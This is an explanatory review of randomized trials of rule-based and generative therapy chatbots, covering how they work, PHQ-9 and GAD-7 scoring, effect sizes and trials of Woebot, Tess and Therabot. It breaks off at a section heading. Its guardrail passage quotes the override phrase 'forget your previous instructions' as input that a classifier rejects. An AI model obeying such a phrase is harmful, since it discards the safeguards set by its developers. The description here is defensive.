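# What randomized trials of therapy chatbots show about rule-based and generative designs

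## How do rule-based and generative therapy chatbots work, and how is a trial of one read?

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that offers psychological help through conversation, usually by text in a phone app. Most deliver some form of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In a rule-based chatbot, people write every reply in advance, and the software selects which one to show. A generative chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, today with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text one piece at a time.

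Rule-based chatbots are much older than generative ones. ELIZA, from the 1960s, sorted users' input by fixed rules and replied mostly with predefined statements, according to *Chatbots as a Tool to Scale Mentoring Processes* (2021). Woebot, introduced in 2017, used a far more elaborate system to deliver CBT. Developers have since turned toward generative AI. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) reports that Woebot's app closed in 2025 and that Wysa, a competitor that began as a rule-based chatbot, now uses generative AI within a fixed framework. Few studies had compared the two designs directly, Du, Ren and colleagues noted in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025).

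### From a message to a reply

Suppose a student wants to tell a chatbot, "I failed my exam and I'm useless." Failing an exam doesn't show that the student is useless. A standard CBT exercise has the student write the thought down, name the distortion in it and write a fairer version. Both rule-based and generative chatbots can lead someone through this exercise, but they differ in how much the student's own words affect the text the chatbot displays.

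In a decision tree, each answer leads to one fixed next question. The strictest version has no text box. The student taps "bad", then "school or work", then "something went wrong", and sees a passage that a writer prepared for everyone who taps those buttons. Because the student can't type "useless", the program can't misinterpret the word or use it.

A text classifier lets the student type. This is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a message to one or more categories from a list. It might file the exam message under "school" and "low mood", and the software would then show the reply that writers had attached to those categories. Woebot Health (2024), the company behind Woebot, gives the example of a user who worries that coworkers dislike them. The classifier files the message under stress or anxiety and under relationship problems, and Woebot then asks the user whether that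 sounds right. Other classifiers pick up mood, what the user is doing, and messages that wander off the prompt. One looks for language that suggests a crisis, after which Woebot offers a list of emergency contacts. The question back to the user is a cheap repair, because a wrong category then costs one "no" instead of a whole misdirected conversation. (Reviewers do not agree on what to call all this: Ni and Jia (2026), in *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care*, put scripted and classifying chatbots in separate classes, where others use one label for both.)

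A free-running LLM composes each reply instead of selecting one from a stock. It treats the student's sentence, the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer as one text to continue. It calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply may well mention the exam, pick up on the word "useless" and ask what happened. It may also mention a resit rule that the student's university does not have. In an undated statement, Woebot Health used this tendency to produce confident falsehoods as a main argument against LLMs in mental healthcare. The company had an interest in making that argument because its own product was rule-based, but its description of the mechanism is the standard one.

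Most developers of generative chatbots for therapy therefore add guardrails, which are checks on what the user writes or the model answers. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe a system that Woebot Health built for an experiment. The student's sentence would go first to a classifier that looks for a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If a message triggers this classifier, the app offers helplines instead of sending the message to the LLM. "I'm useless" states no such intent, so it would presumably pass. A second classifier then rejects gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". Next, the software puts the sentence into a prompt with rules that clinicians helped to write. These rules forbid the LLM to diagnose, to give medical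 advice, or to use offensive language even when repeating the user's words. A commercial filter screens both the prompt and the answer for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm content. Finally, the software checks the answer's format and searches the answer for banned words before showing it to the student.

Some developers have their chatbots switch to prewritten replies at dangerous points in a conversation. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) describes a system by Vossen and colleagues in which any message about suicide or self-harm bypasses ChatGPT and brings up a fixed reply with crisis lines. Such mixtures are common, so a chatbot described as "generative" often generates only some of its replies.

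Clinicians can review prewritten replies before any user sees them, which is a great advantage. But that review doesn't cover when the software shows each reply, and a harmless line such as "That sounds like a step forward" can be an awful answer to the wrong message. Woebot drew criticism in 2018 for inadvertently endorsing child sexual exploitation, according to Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots*, although people had written all its replies. Scripts also take a lot of work to write, and *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* (2024) adds that they tend to make conversation impersonal or repetitive.

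A generated reply can fit the student's exact words, but nobody can read it beforehand, so developers can only test a sample of replies. Before their experiment, Campellone and colleagues had testers play 42 invented characters and look for replies that broke the rules. This was sensible, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond to a real user. Automatic checks on output catch recognizable kinds of text, such as slurs, but they can miss a polite reply that agrees with the student that the exam was revealing, because it contains no banned word.

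It is not obvious that a better fit should relieve symptoms. In CBT the student does the work, and Woebot Health argued in a preview of its experiment that success therefore "does not depend on perfect understanding" by the chatbot. On this view, LLMs would help people stay engaged more than they would improve the technique. Du and colleagues, however, hold that the limited flexibility of rule-based chatbots often hinders a working alliance, meaning the bond and agreement on goals between a client and a therapist, or a user and a chatbot. If they are right, a student who feels misunderstood may never get to rewriting the thought. Both views are conjectures about mechanism, and only trials can settle which mechanism matters more.

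### Putting a number on distress

Trials of chatbots mostly rely on two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Of the 39 trials gathered in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), 23 used the PHQ-9 and 21 used the GAD-7. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points). Totals run from 0 to 27, and symptoms count as mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. The GAD-7 has seven items with the same answer options and two-week window, so its totals run from 0 to 21. Because of that window, the final questionnaire in a two-week trial covers the whole trial, including the first day.

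A score on either questionnaire is not a diagnosis. On the PHQ-9, 88% of people whom a semi-structured psychiatric interview identifies as depressed score at or above the usual cut-off of 10, and 86% of the others score below it. These figures come from pooled data on about 44,500 people, cited in *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (2025).

There is less agreement on how many points a score must change for a person to notice a difference. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (2026) counts a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 as meaningful. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) instead looked for the change that gives a patient an even chance of "feeling better", and let it vary with how severe the symptoms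 were at the start. These thresholds apply to one person's change over time, so they are not the right measure for judging the gap between two group averages, which is what a trial reports.

### An effect size by hand

People often feel better after a few weeks whatever they do, partly because they tend to sign up when they feel worst, so improvement alone doesn't show that a program worked. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* (2024) reviewed eight studies of patients waiting for face-to-face therapy. Symptoms fell moderately among patients who used digital programs, but no more than among those who only waited or read a self-help book.

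So researchers need a comparison group, and they assign people to groups at random. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, explain that randomization removes bias in who gets which treatment, including bias from traits that nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance, especially in small trials. The comparison group may be a waitlist control, which gets nothing during the trial and the treatment afterwards; an active control, which gets something to use, such as a workbook or another chatbot; or a usual care group, which gets whatever treatment its members would ordinarily get.

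Take an invented trial with 150 people, 50 each for a chatbot, a CBT workbook and a waitlist. Every group starts with a mean PHQ-9 score of 14. After four weeks the chatbot group's mean is 9.5 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean) of 4.8. The waitlist's mean is 12.5 with a standard deviation of 5.2. The effect size is the difference between the means divided by the spread, and with equal groups the calculation goes like this:

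Combined spread = √[(4.8² + 5.2²) / 2] = √25.04 ≈ 5.0

Effect size = (12.5 − 9.5) / 5.0 = 0.60

This is Cohen's *d*. Most reviews report Hedges' *g*, which applies a small-sample correction that makes no visible difference here. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The chatbot group improved by 4.5 points, but the waitlist group improved by 1.5 without any help, so only the 3-point difference is evidence of the chatbot's effect.

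Now let the workbook group finish at a mean of 11.0, also with a standard deviation of 5.2.

| Chatbot compared with | Difference in PHQ-9 points | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| Workbook | 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 |

The effect halves when the chatbot is compared with the workbook instead of the waitlist, even though the chatbot, its users and their final scores are the same. With only 50 people per group, the confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is wide. Against the waitlist, the benefit could be anything from small to large. Against the workbook, the interval includes zero, so the chatbot may add nothing, but it may also have a respectable benefit.

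Real trials of psychotherapy show the same pattern. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials and found an effect of 0.95 against waitlists but 0.63 against usual care. People in therapy improved about equally in both sets of trials, but people on waitlists improved by 0.37 from start to finish, compared with 0.64 for people in usual care. One proposed explanation is that people who expect treatment soon put off changing anything until it arrives. All the therapies in that analysis involved some human support, so the exact figures do not apply to automated chatbots. There is less evidence on digital programs, but it points the same way. In *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (2023), the program beat its control on at least one outcome in all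 nine trials with only a waitlist, and in four of the six with an active control.

### Blinding and dropout

Blinding means keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. Hopewell and colleagues warn that participants may respond more favorably when they know they have received the new treatment, and that this matters most for subjective outcomes. PHQ-9 scores are highly subjective, and people on a waitlist know they haven't received the chatbot. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly for this reason. Blinding is feasible when both groups talk to a chatbot. Campellone and colleagues could attempt it because their participants used either a generative or a rule-based version of the same product.

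Attrition, the share of participants who do not complete the outcome assessments, can distort a result even after perfect randomization. In the invented chatbot group, for example, 15 of the 50 members might get no benefit, stay at 14 points and quit in frustration. The remaining 35 would average about 7.6. Compared with the waitlist's average of 12.5, the chatbot's benefit would appear to be 4.9 points instead of 3, only because the people it didn't help were missing from the final assessment.

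Researchers usually guard against bias from attrition with an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. This requires final scores even for people who never gave any. Statisticians can estimate the missing scores, but Hopewell and colleagues caution that the estimates avoid bias only under strong assumptions about why people left. Attrition is different from engagement, which is how much people use the chatbot. Someone can stop using the app on day two and still fill in the final questionnaire.

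### Three questions that need different trials

Researchers can test whether a generative chatbot works by comparing it with an alternative, such as waiting or using a workbook, without including a rule-based chatbot in the trial.

Finding out whether a generative chatbot works better than a rule-based one requires a trial that randomizes people between the two. Effect sizes from separate trials can't answer the question if the chatbots were tested against different alternatives. If one team tests a generative chatbot against a waitlist and gets 0.60, and another tests a rule-based chatbot against a workbook and gets 0.30, the two programs may be equally good. Published trials differ in this way. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, compared the rule-based chatbot Woebot with information alone, whereas Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues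 (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, compared the generative chatbot Therabot with a waitlist. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) found that chatbot design was so closely tied to year, country, type of therapy and comparison group that its reviewers declined to draw causal conclusions about design.

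Trials that compare the two designs directly need many participants. If both chatbots help, the difference between them is probably small, and a trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A smaller trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the designs are equally effective. To show that one is no worse than the other, researchers run a non-inferiority trial. They state beforehand the largest shortfall they would accept, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it.

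Judging whether a chatbot is as safe as the alternative it was tested against requires a count of harms in each group. Average symptom scores are not enough, because a group's mean can improve while a few of its members get much worse. Researchers record adverse events, meaning any harmful occurrence during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Hopewell and colleagues state that randomized trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. For example, if 100 people use a chatbot and none has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, or 3,000 people in an app with 100,000 users. That estimate also assumes that researchers tracked adverse events, but in 23 of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring or adverse-event data.

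## What did trials of rule-based chatbots find?

The first randomized trial of a text-based therapy chatbot tested Woebot on university students in 2017. It found a moderate effect on depression and none on anxiety. Researchers have since tested Woebot and similar programs on people who drink too much, new mothers and the general public, and most of these trials found smaller effects.

### Woebot against an e-book

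Fitzpatrick and colleagues used social media to recruit 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a US university community who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. A computer randomly assigned 34 of them to use Woebot for two weeks. The other 36 got a link to *Depression in College Students*, a free e-book from the US National Institute of Mental Health that describes symptoms and treatments but doesn't teach CBT.

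Woebot opened each conversation by asking what the student was doing and how they felt, then taught a piece of CBT through a short video or a word game. Everyone went through the same decision tree. Students could tap a suggested answer or type their own, and at certain points the software analysed the typed text to pick the next branch. Students checked in 12 times on average over the two weeks.

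At the end of the trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, after adjustment for starting scores. Fitzpatrick and colleagues put the effect size at 0.44. With 70 participants, a simple confidence interval around that figure runs from about 0 to 0.9. Their own test was more precise because it adjusted for starting scores, and it showed a significant difference (P = .017). Woebot probably did better than the e-book, but the trial gives only a rough estimate of how much better.

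Anxiety did not differ between the groups, with final GAD-7 averages of 17.4 for Woebot and 16.8 for the e-book. Among students who finished the trial, anxiety fell in both groups. Fitzpatrick and colleagues took this as a sign that the e-book was a fairly strong comparison, though ordinary recovery over two weeks could also explain the drop.

Uneven dropout somewhat weakens the depression result. In the e-book group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% in the Woebot group. The analysis estimated their missing scores by assuming that people who left resembled similar people who stayed. If the 11 or so missing e-book readers had instead quit because they felt better, and had finished at the Woebot group's average, the gap between the groups would shrink from 2.5 points to about 1.8.

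The results for individual questions are also odd, because one would expect a program that targets negative thoughts to improve low mood first. In the Woebot group, the PHQ-9 item on slowed or restless movement improved by 2.09 standard deviations, three times as much as any other item. The item on feeling down improved by 0.14 and the one on energy by 0.06.

The researchers did not register the trial publicly, so there is no independent record of which outcomes they planned to test. Staff of Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot, were among the authors, and the company knew who was in which group. There was no follow-up after the final questionnaire. Since the e-book taught no CBT, the trial can't separate the value of the chatbot from the value of the CBT it contained, and a good CBT workbook might have done as well. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend an interactive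 online CBT program as the comparison for future trials.

When asked for the worst thing about Woebot, ten users named its limits in conversation, such as failing to understand a reply or getting confused by an unexpected one. Four had got stuck in loops. A generative chatbot ought to fix these problems. The students who reported them were nonetheless in the group whose depression improved.

### The same design with Tess

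Tess, made by X2AI, accepted free text and answered with statements that mental health professionals had written or reviewed. It drew on several therapies besides CBT. After each exercise, it asked users whether the exercise had helped, and it offered more of the kinds they liked.

Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, tested Tess on 75 students from 15 US universities. One group used Tess for two weeks with daily messages, and another for four weeks with less frequent messages. The control group got the same e-book as in the Woebot trial. Both Tess groups ended with significantly less anxiety than the e-book group, a difference the Woebot trial had not found. Only the two-week group had significantly less depression than the e-book group. Fulmer and colleagues report an effect size of 0.68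 for depression, larger than Woebot's, and suggest that Tess's mix of therapies may explain the larger effect.

One simpler explanation is that the groups were measured at different times. The two-week group filled in its final questionnaires after two weeks and the e-book group after four, so exams in the third and fourth weeks could have produced the only significant effect on depression. The e-book group also started out more anxious, with an average GAD-7 score of 9.5 against 6.7 and 7.5 in the Tess groups, and it is unclear from the paper whether the tests adjusted for this. The paper also describes one overall difference as significant but gives a P value of .3, presumably a misprint.

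The e-book group's symptoms got slightly worse during the trial. Fulmer and colleagues wonder whether the e-book made readers more aware of their symptoms without treating them. If so, Tess looked more effective partly because the e-book made its readers worse.

As an example of Tess's empathy, the paper quoted a reply to a lonely user that matches word for word one that Fitzpatrick and colleagues had attributed to Woebot a year earlier. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, deleted the quotation as an oversight. They could not replace it with a real one because X2AI had gone out of business and the transcripts no longer existed, so nobody can now check what Tess sent to the students. The correction also states that the trial was designed to copy the Woebot study's method. It does not change the results.

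 X2AI's part in the trial was large: the company provided the data collection and analysis, with one co-author acting as an outside representative.

### Woebot for substance use and after childbirth

The next Woebot trials were not limited to students. In *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*, Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021) recruited 180 US adults with signs of problematic substance use, mostly drinking, during the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic. For eight weeks, 88 had access to a version of Woebot adapted to substance use and 92 were on a waitlist. Four of the paper's nine authors worked for Woebot Health.

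The main outcome was the number of "substance use occasions" in the past month. A day of drinking counted as one occasion, as did a day of using any other drug, so a day with both alcohol and cannabis counted as two. Participants averaged about 30 occasions at the start. The average fell by 9.1 in the Woebot group and by 3.3 in the waitlist group (P = .039). Based on the paper's standard errors, Woebot's true advantage could be anywhere from about half an occasion to 11 occasions a month.

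The groups did not differ significantly on any other outcome, including cravings, problems caused by substance use, anxiety and depression. Depression scores fell by 1.6 points with Woebot and by 1.7 on the waitlist. In an earlier study without a control group, Prochaska's team found that depression and anxiety fell significantly among users of the same program. Because depression fell about as much on the waitlist in the randomized trial, such a fall is weak evidence that the program works.

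Prochaska and colleagues suggest that Woebot didn't improve mood in this trial because participants were less depressed at the start than those in earlier studies. This explanation is only partly convincing, since 46% of the participants had at least moderate symptoms of depression.

Two trials tested Woebot on new mothers. One, reported by Suharwardy, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) in *Feasibility and impact of a mental health chatbot on postpartum mental health*, followed 192 US women for six weeks. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 1.32 points in the chatbot group (P = .025), according to a poster on the trial by Gunaseelan, Ramachandran and colleagues, *Efficacy of an Automated Conversational Agent on Postpartum Mental Health*. In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, Im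 and Woo (2025) record this as an improvement over usual care.

But the groups did not differ on anxiety or on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire designed for new mothers. The PHQ-9 includes questions about sleep and tiredness, which a newborn affects in any mother, so it is not clearly the better measure of the two. A drop of 1.32 points is also small for one person, well below the 5 points that some researchers consider meaningful.

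The second trial, reported in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026), was designed to recruit 450 people who had given birth within the past three months, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 on depression. The sponsor, Woebot Health (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *W-PPMA for Postpartum Mothers*), ended enrollment early. The paper's stated reasons are that the trial had already met its target for a diverse sample and that stopping would bring results sooner. The results appeared in October 2026, almost three years after recruitment ended and after Woebot's app had closed.

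Of the remaining 267 participants, 97 had symptoms of depression at the start. Among those 97, average depression scores fell by 0.7 points over eight weeks with Woebot and did not change on the waitlist. The effect was 0.16, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.56, so the result is compatible with no benefit and with a benefit as large as the one in the 2017 trial. Perceived stress fell significantly more with Woebot, but it was one of several exploratory outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues correctly conclude that the program met the trial's primary aims, which concerned whether people found it usable, acceptable and satisfying.

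### Ten days of button-pressing in Hong Kong

Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, tested a rule-based design about as strict as any, in which users could only choose among prepared answers. Psychologists and trained well-being officers wrote ten conversations on topics such as stress, anger and loneliness. Each lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and users got one a day in random order. The 285 participants came from the general public and did not need to have symptoms; 140 got the chatbots and 145 were on a waitlist. All four authors worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and none listed a company affiliation.

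Chatbot users' final PHQ-9 average was 0.51 points lower than the waitlist's, an effect of 0.09 that was not statistically significant (P = .42). For anxiety, the gap was 0.20 points. The paper's abstract gives a larger effect on depressive symptoms, 0.26, but that figure compares chatbot users with themselves ten days earlier.

The chatbot users started slightly more depressed than the waitlist group. Their scores fell by about 1.0 point while the waitlist group's barely changed, so comparing the changes instead of the final scores gives an effect nearer 0.2. The PHQ-9 is also an imprecise measure for a ten-day program, because it covers the previous two weeks, which included days before the first conversation. A small effect on depression is therefore possible, but the two groups' scores were practically the same at the follow-up.

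The clearest benefit was on a different outcome, the intention to use online self-care in the coming week, with an effect of 0.59 after ten days. Much of that difference arose because intention fell in the waitlist group, which had no chatbot to use. Knowledge about mental health also improved more with the chatbots (0.27), as expected after ten lessons on the subject. Participants' confidence in their ability to practice self-care did not differ between groups. Neither early gain lasted to the follow-up, which Tong and colleagues place at one month, although their schedule puts it on day 21.

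By the follow-up, 27% of the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 9% of the waitlist, the reverse of the pattern in the 2017 Woebot trial. Across both groups, those who dropped out had been more depressed at the start than those who stayed, with average PHQ-9 scores of 9.6 and 7.0. If this biased the later results, it probably made the chatbot look more effective than it was.

### Comparisons with something more than a waitlist

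A few trials gave the control group something closer to a rival treatment. In a trial of XiaoE, a Chinese CBT chatbot, He and colleagues randomized 148 college students to XiaoE, an e-book or a general-purpose chatbot. According to Im and Woo, XiaoE reduced depression more than either alternative, and students also rated their working alliance with it more highly. Its advantage over the general-purpose chatbot suggests that the therapeutic content matters, not just the chatting. But the students used XiaoE for only one week, and Im and Woo give no effect size.

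A second trial of Woebot's substance use program, with 258 adults, compared it with educational material sent by email. CED Clinic's *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, a medical practice's summary of the published paper, reports that Woebot again reduced substance use occasions significantly more than the emails did. The summary gives no effect size, and the analysis covered only 202 of the 258 people. This would be the only finding in the Woebot trials to hold up against a stronger control, and it concerns substance use rather than depression.

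The scoping review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group. According to the review, the trial reported no significance testing. Without a confidence interval, "noninferior" means little more than that the two groups' averages looked similar.

Im and Woo's review covers two more small trials. MacNeill and colleagues gave Wysa to Canadian adults with arthritis or diabetes in a four-week trial of 68 people, and depression and anxiety fell more than in the control group. Im and Woo class Wysa as a hybrid because it combines rules with text classifiers, but an LLM did not write its replies at the time. Karkosz and colleagues tested Fido, a Polish CBT chatbot, on 81 young adults with mild symptoms. Im and Woo report that depression and anxiety fell and stayed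 lower a month later, but they do not report that symptoms fell further than in the comparison group. That comparison matters because the waitlist in the substance use trial improved just as much as the Woebot group.

### Do the benefits shrink?

The trials with usable details on depression line up as follows.

| Chatbot and participants | Compared with | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Wysa, 68 adults with arthritis or diabetes | Control group | Better; no effect size given |
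| Woebot, 70 students | E-book | 0.44 |
| Tess, 75 students | E-book | 0.68 reported; significant in one of two groups |
| XiaoE, 148 students | E-book; general-purpose chatbot | Better than both; no effect size given |
| Woebot, 180 adults with substance use problems | Waitlist | No difference |
| Woebot, 192 new mothers | Usual care | Better on one questionnaire, no difference on another |
| Woebot, 267 new mothers | Waitlist | 0.16 among the 97 with symptoms; inconclusive |
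| Hong Kong chatbots, 285 adults | Waitlist | 0.09; not significant |

Every trial with fewer than 150 people found a benefit, and the larger ones found little or none. Chance would produce some of this pattern even if all the chatbots were equally good. With 35 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores reaches significance only if the estimated effect is about 0.48 standard deviations or more. If a chatbot's true effect is 0.2, a trial that small will either find no significant effect or greatly overestimate it, and journals and companies have more reason to publicize the overestimates.

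Even the larger trials in the table are too small to measure an effect of 0.2 well. Two other trials of rule-based chatbots were large enough, one of Minder with 1,489 Canadian students and one of Vitalk with 836 health workers in Malawi. They provide better evidence of how large the effect is than any trial in the table.

Mild symptoms are another possible reason for the weak results, since someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 7 has little room to improve. This fits the Hong Kong trial, where the average starting score was about 7.5, and the 2017 Woebot trial, where it was nearly 14. It doesn't fit the Tess trial, where users started at around 7 and supposedly improved the most, or the second trial on new mothers, where the estimated effect was small even among those with symptoms. Severity may well matter, but these trials can't show it because people with mild and severe symptoms were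 mostly in different trials with different chatbots.

Psychotherapy usually looks best against a waitlist, but here the waitlist trials produced the weakest results for depression and the e-book trials some of the strongest. The e-book trials were small and short and drew heavily on students, so they don't show that these chatbots do better against stronger controls. An e-book is also a weak control. In the Woebot trial, only 13 people in that group left comments suggesting that they had read it. Reviewers also disagree on how to classify the controls. Im and Woo list usual care for the 192 new mothers, whereas the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents* lists an active control for what is evidently the same trial.

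Company involvement does not clearly explain the differences in results either. Woebot Health employees co-wrote the papers on all four Woebot trials in the table, and those papers reported a null result for mood and an inconclusive one. The company's decisions before publication are more worrying because no statistical test can correct for them afterwards. Woebot Health stopped recruiting for the only trial it had planned to make large enough to detect a modest effect on depression.

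## How much do generative chatbots help, and compared with what?

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot appeared in March 2025 and reported larger benefits than most trials of rule-based chatbots had. Its control group was a waitlist. In a larger trial, published in January 2026, the control group got a CBT workbook and improved about as much as the chatbot group.

### Therabot against a waitlist

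Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had major depression, 116 had generalized anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many were in more than one group. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to a chatbot called Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Everyone filled in questionnaires at weeks four and eight. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, describes some participants as diagnosed with an eating disorder, but the review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that this group was at risk and did not have an established disorder.

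Dartmouth's Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, had been developing Therabot since 2019. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog post by a mental health researcher, the work took over 100,000 human hours. Much of it went into fine-tuning, which means training an existing LLM further on chosen examples. These were expert-curated therapy dialogues based on newer forms of CBT. Judging by the paper's references, the starting point was Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models from 2023. In an interview with CrisisTalk, Jacobson described prompting, in which developers only give a finished model written instructions, as working on the surface, whereas fine-tuning changes how the model itself works.

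Therabot had no script. If it detected suicidal thoughts or similar danger, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Trained staff also checked Therabot's replies, but only after users had received them.

After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores among participants with depression had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist, a gap of 3.5 points. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, a gap of 3.7. If the 142 participants with depression were split evenly between the groups, a simple confidence interval for the four-week gap runs from about 1.5 to 5.5 points. Therabot was clearly better than the waitlist, but the trial was too small to estimate the difference precisely.

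Dividing the 3.5 points by the spread of the changes, about 6 points, gives a medium effect size of 0.58. Heinz and colleagues report a large effect, between 0.85 and 0.90, because they used a statistical model that treats scores as ordered categories instead of amounts. Their effects for the other two conditions were also large at four weeks: 0.84 for anxiety (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). By week eight, the effect was 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for weight concerns. The week-eight effect on weight concerns is especially uncertain, since its confidence interval starts at 0.07.

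### Where the 51% comes from

The trial's better-known figures come from Dartmouth's announcement, which said that Therabot's users had a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These figures compare users with themselves before the trial and don't subtract the improvement in the waitlist group.

Depression scores among Therabot users fell by 7.9 points, or 51%, so they must have started at roughly 15.5. If the waitlist group started at about the same score, its fall of 4.2 points was a 27% reduction without a chatbot. Therabot's own contribution was the remaining 24 percentage points, so more than half of the publicized improvement would probably have happened anyway.

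The same problem affects claims of "clinically meaningful" change. On average, Therabot's users passed the 5-point threshold for such change on the PHQ-9, but the waitlist group came within a point of it.

Jacobson also compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Nobody in the trial received cognitive therapy, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients from other studies, who entered treatment in different ways and had different problems. The comparison may be right. Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Jacobson's lab is based, recommends testing it by comparing Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy, and also recommends a trial with an active control.

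### Six hours of conversation, with staff watching

About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot at least once. On average they sent 260 messages, used it on 24 different days and spent a little over six hours with it. These figures must cover the whole study, not four weeks as the center's summary says, because one person used Therabot on 60 days. The number of messages per person ranged from 1 to 1,557. Jacobson reports that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when no therapist would be available.

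Users rated their working alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, similar to the ratings outpatients in earlier research gave human therapists. So people can form an alliance with a generative chatbot. The trial had no rule-based chatbot, so it can't show whether people form a stronger alliance with a generative chatbot than with a rule-based one. It also can't show whether the alliance relieved symptoms, because people who are getting better for other reasons may rate their chatbot more warmly.

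Staff stepped in 28 times. In 15 cases they contacted a participant over a safety concern, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts. In the other 13 they corrected an inappropriate chatbot reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages.

That rate sounds very low, and it is hard to reconcile with an earlier test. Jacobson told Dartmouth that in evaluations more than two years before, over 90% of Therabot's replies were consistent with good practice. If even 5% of replies in the trial had fallen short, more than a thousand would have been poor. Either Therabot had improved enormously, or staff corrected only the replies that seemed dangerous and let mediocre ones pass. The second explanation is at least partly right, because a research team wouldn't phone a participant about a bland or badly timed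 reply.

The trial tested a chatbot backed by staff who could call users in danger. Nobody knows how those 15 participants would have fared without a call. Heinz said in the announcement that no generative chatbot was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

The trial had several other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about a quarter were already receiving other treatment. The Mental Elf adds that the sample was well educated and probably more open to AI than most people. But only seven people dropped out in eight weeks, so missing scores can't explain the result.

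In *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter in MindSite News, the chair of a psychotherapists' network objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the control group did nothing. Therapists also have a stake in the question, but both observations are correct. Jacobson and Heinz have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to the public. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start.

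### The same course as a chatbot or a workbook

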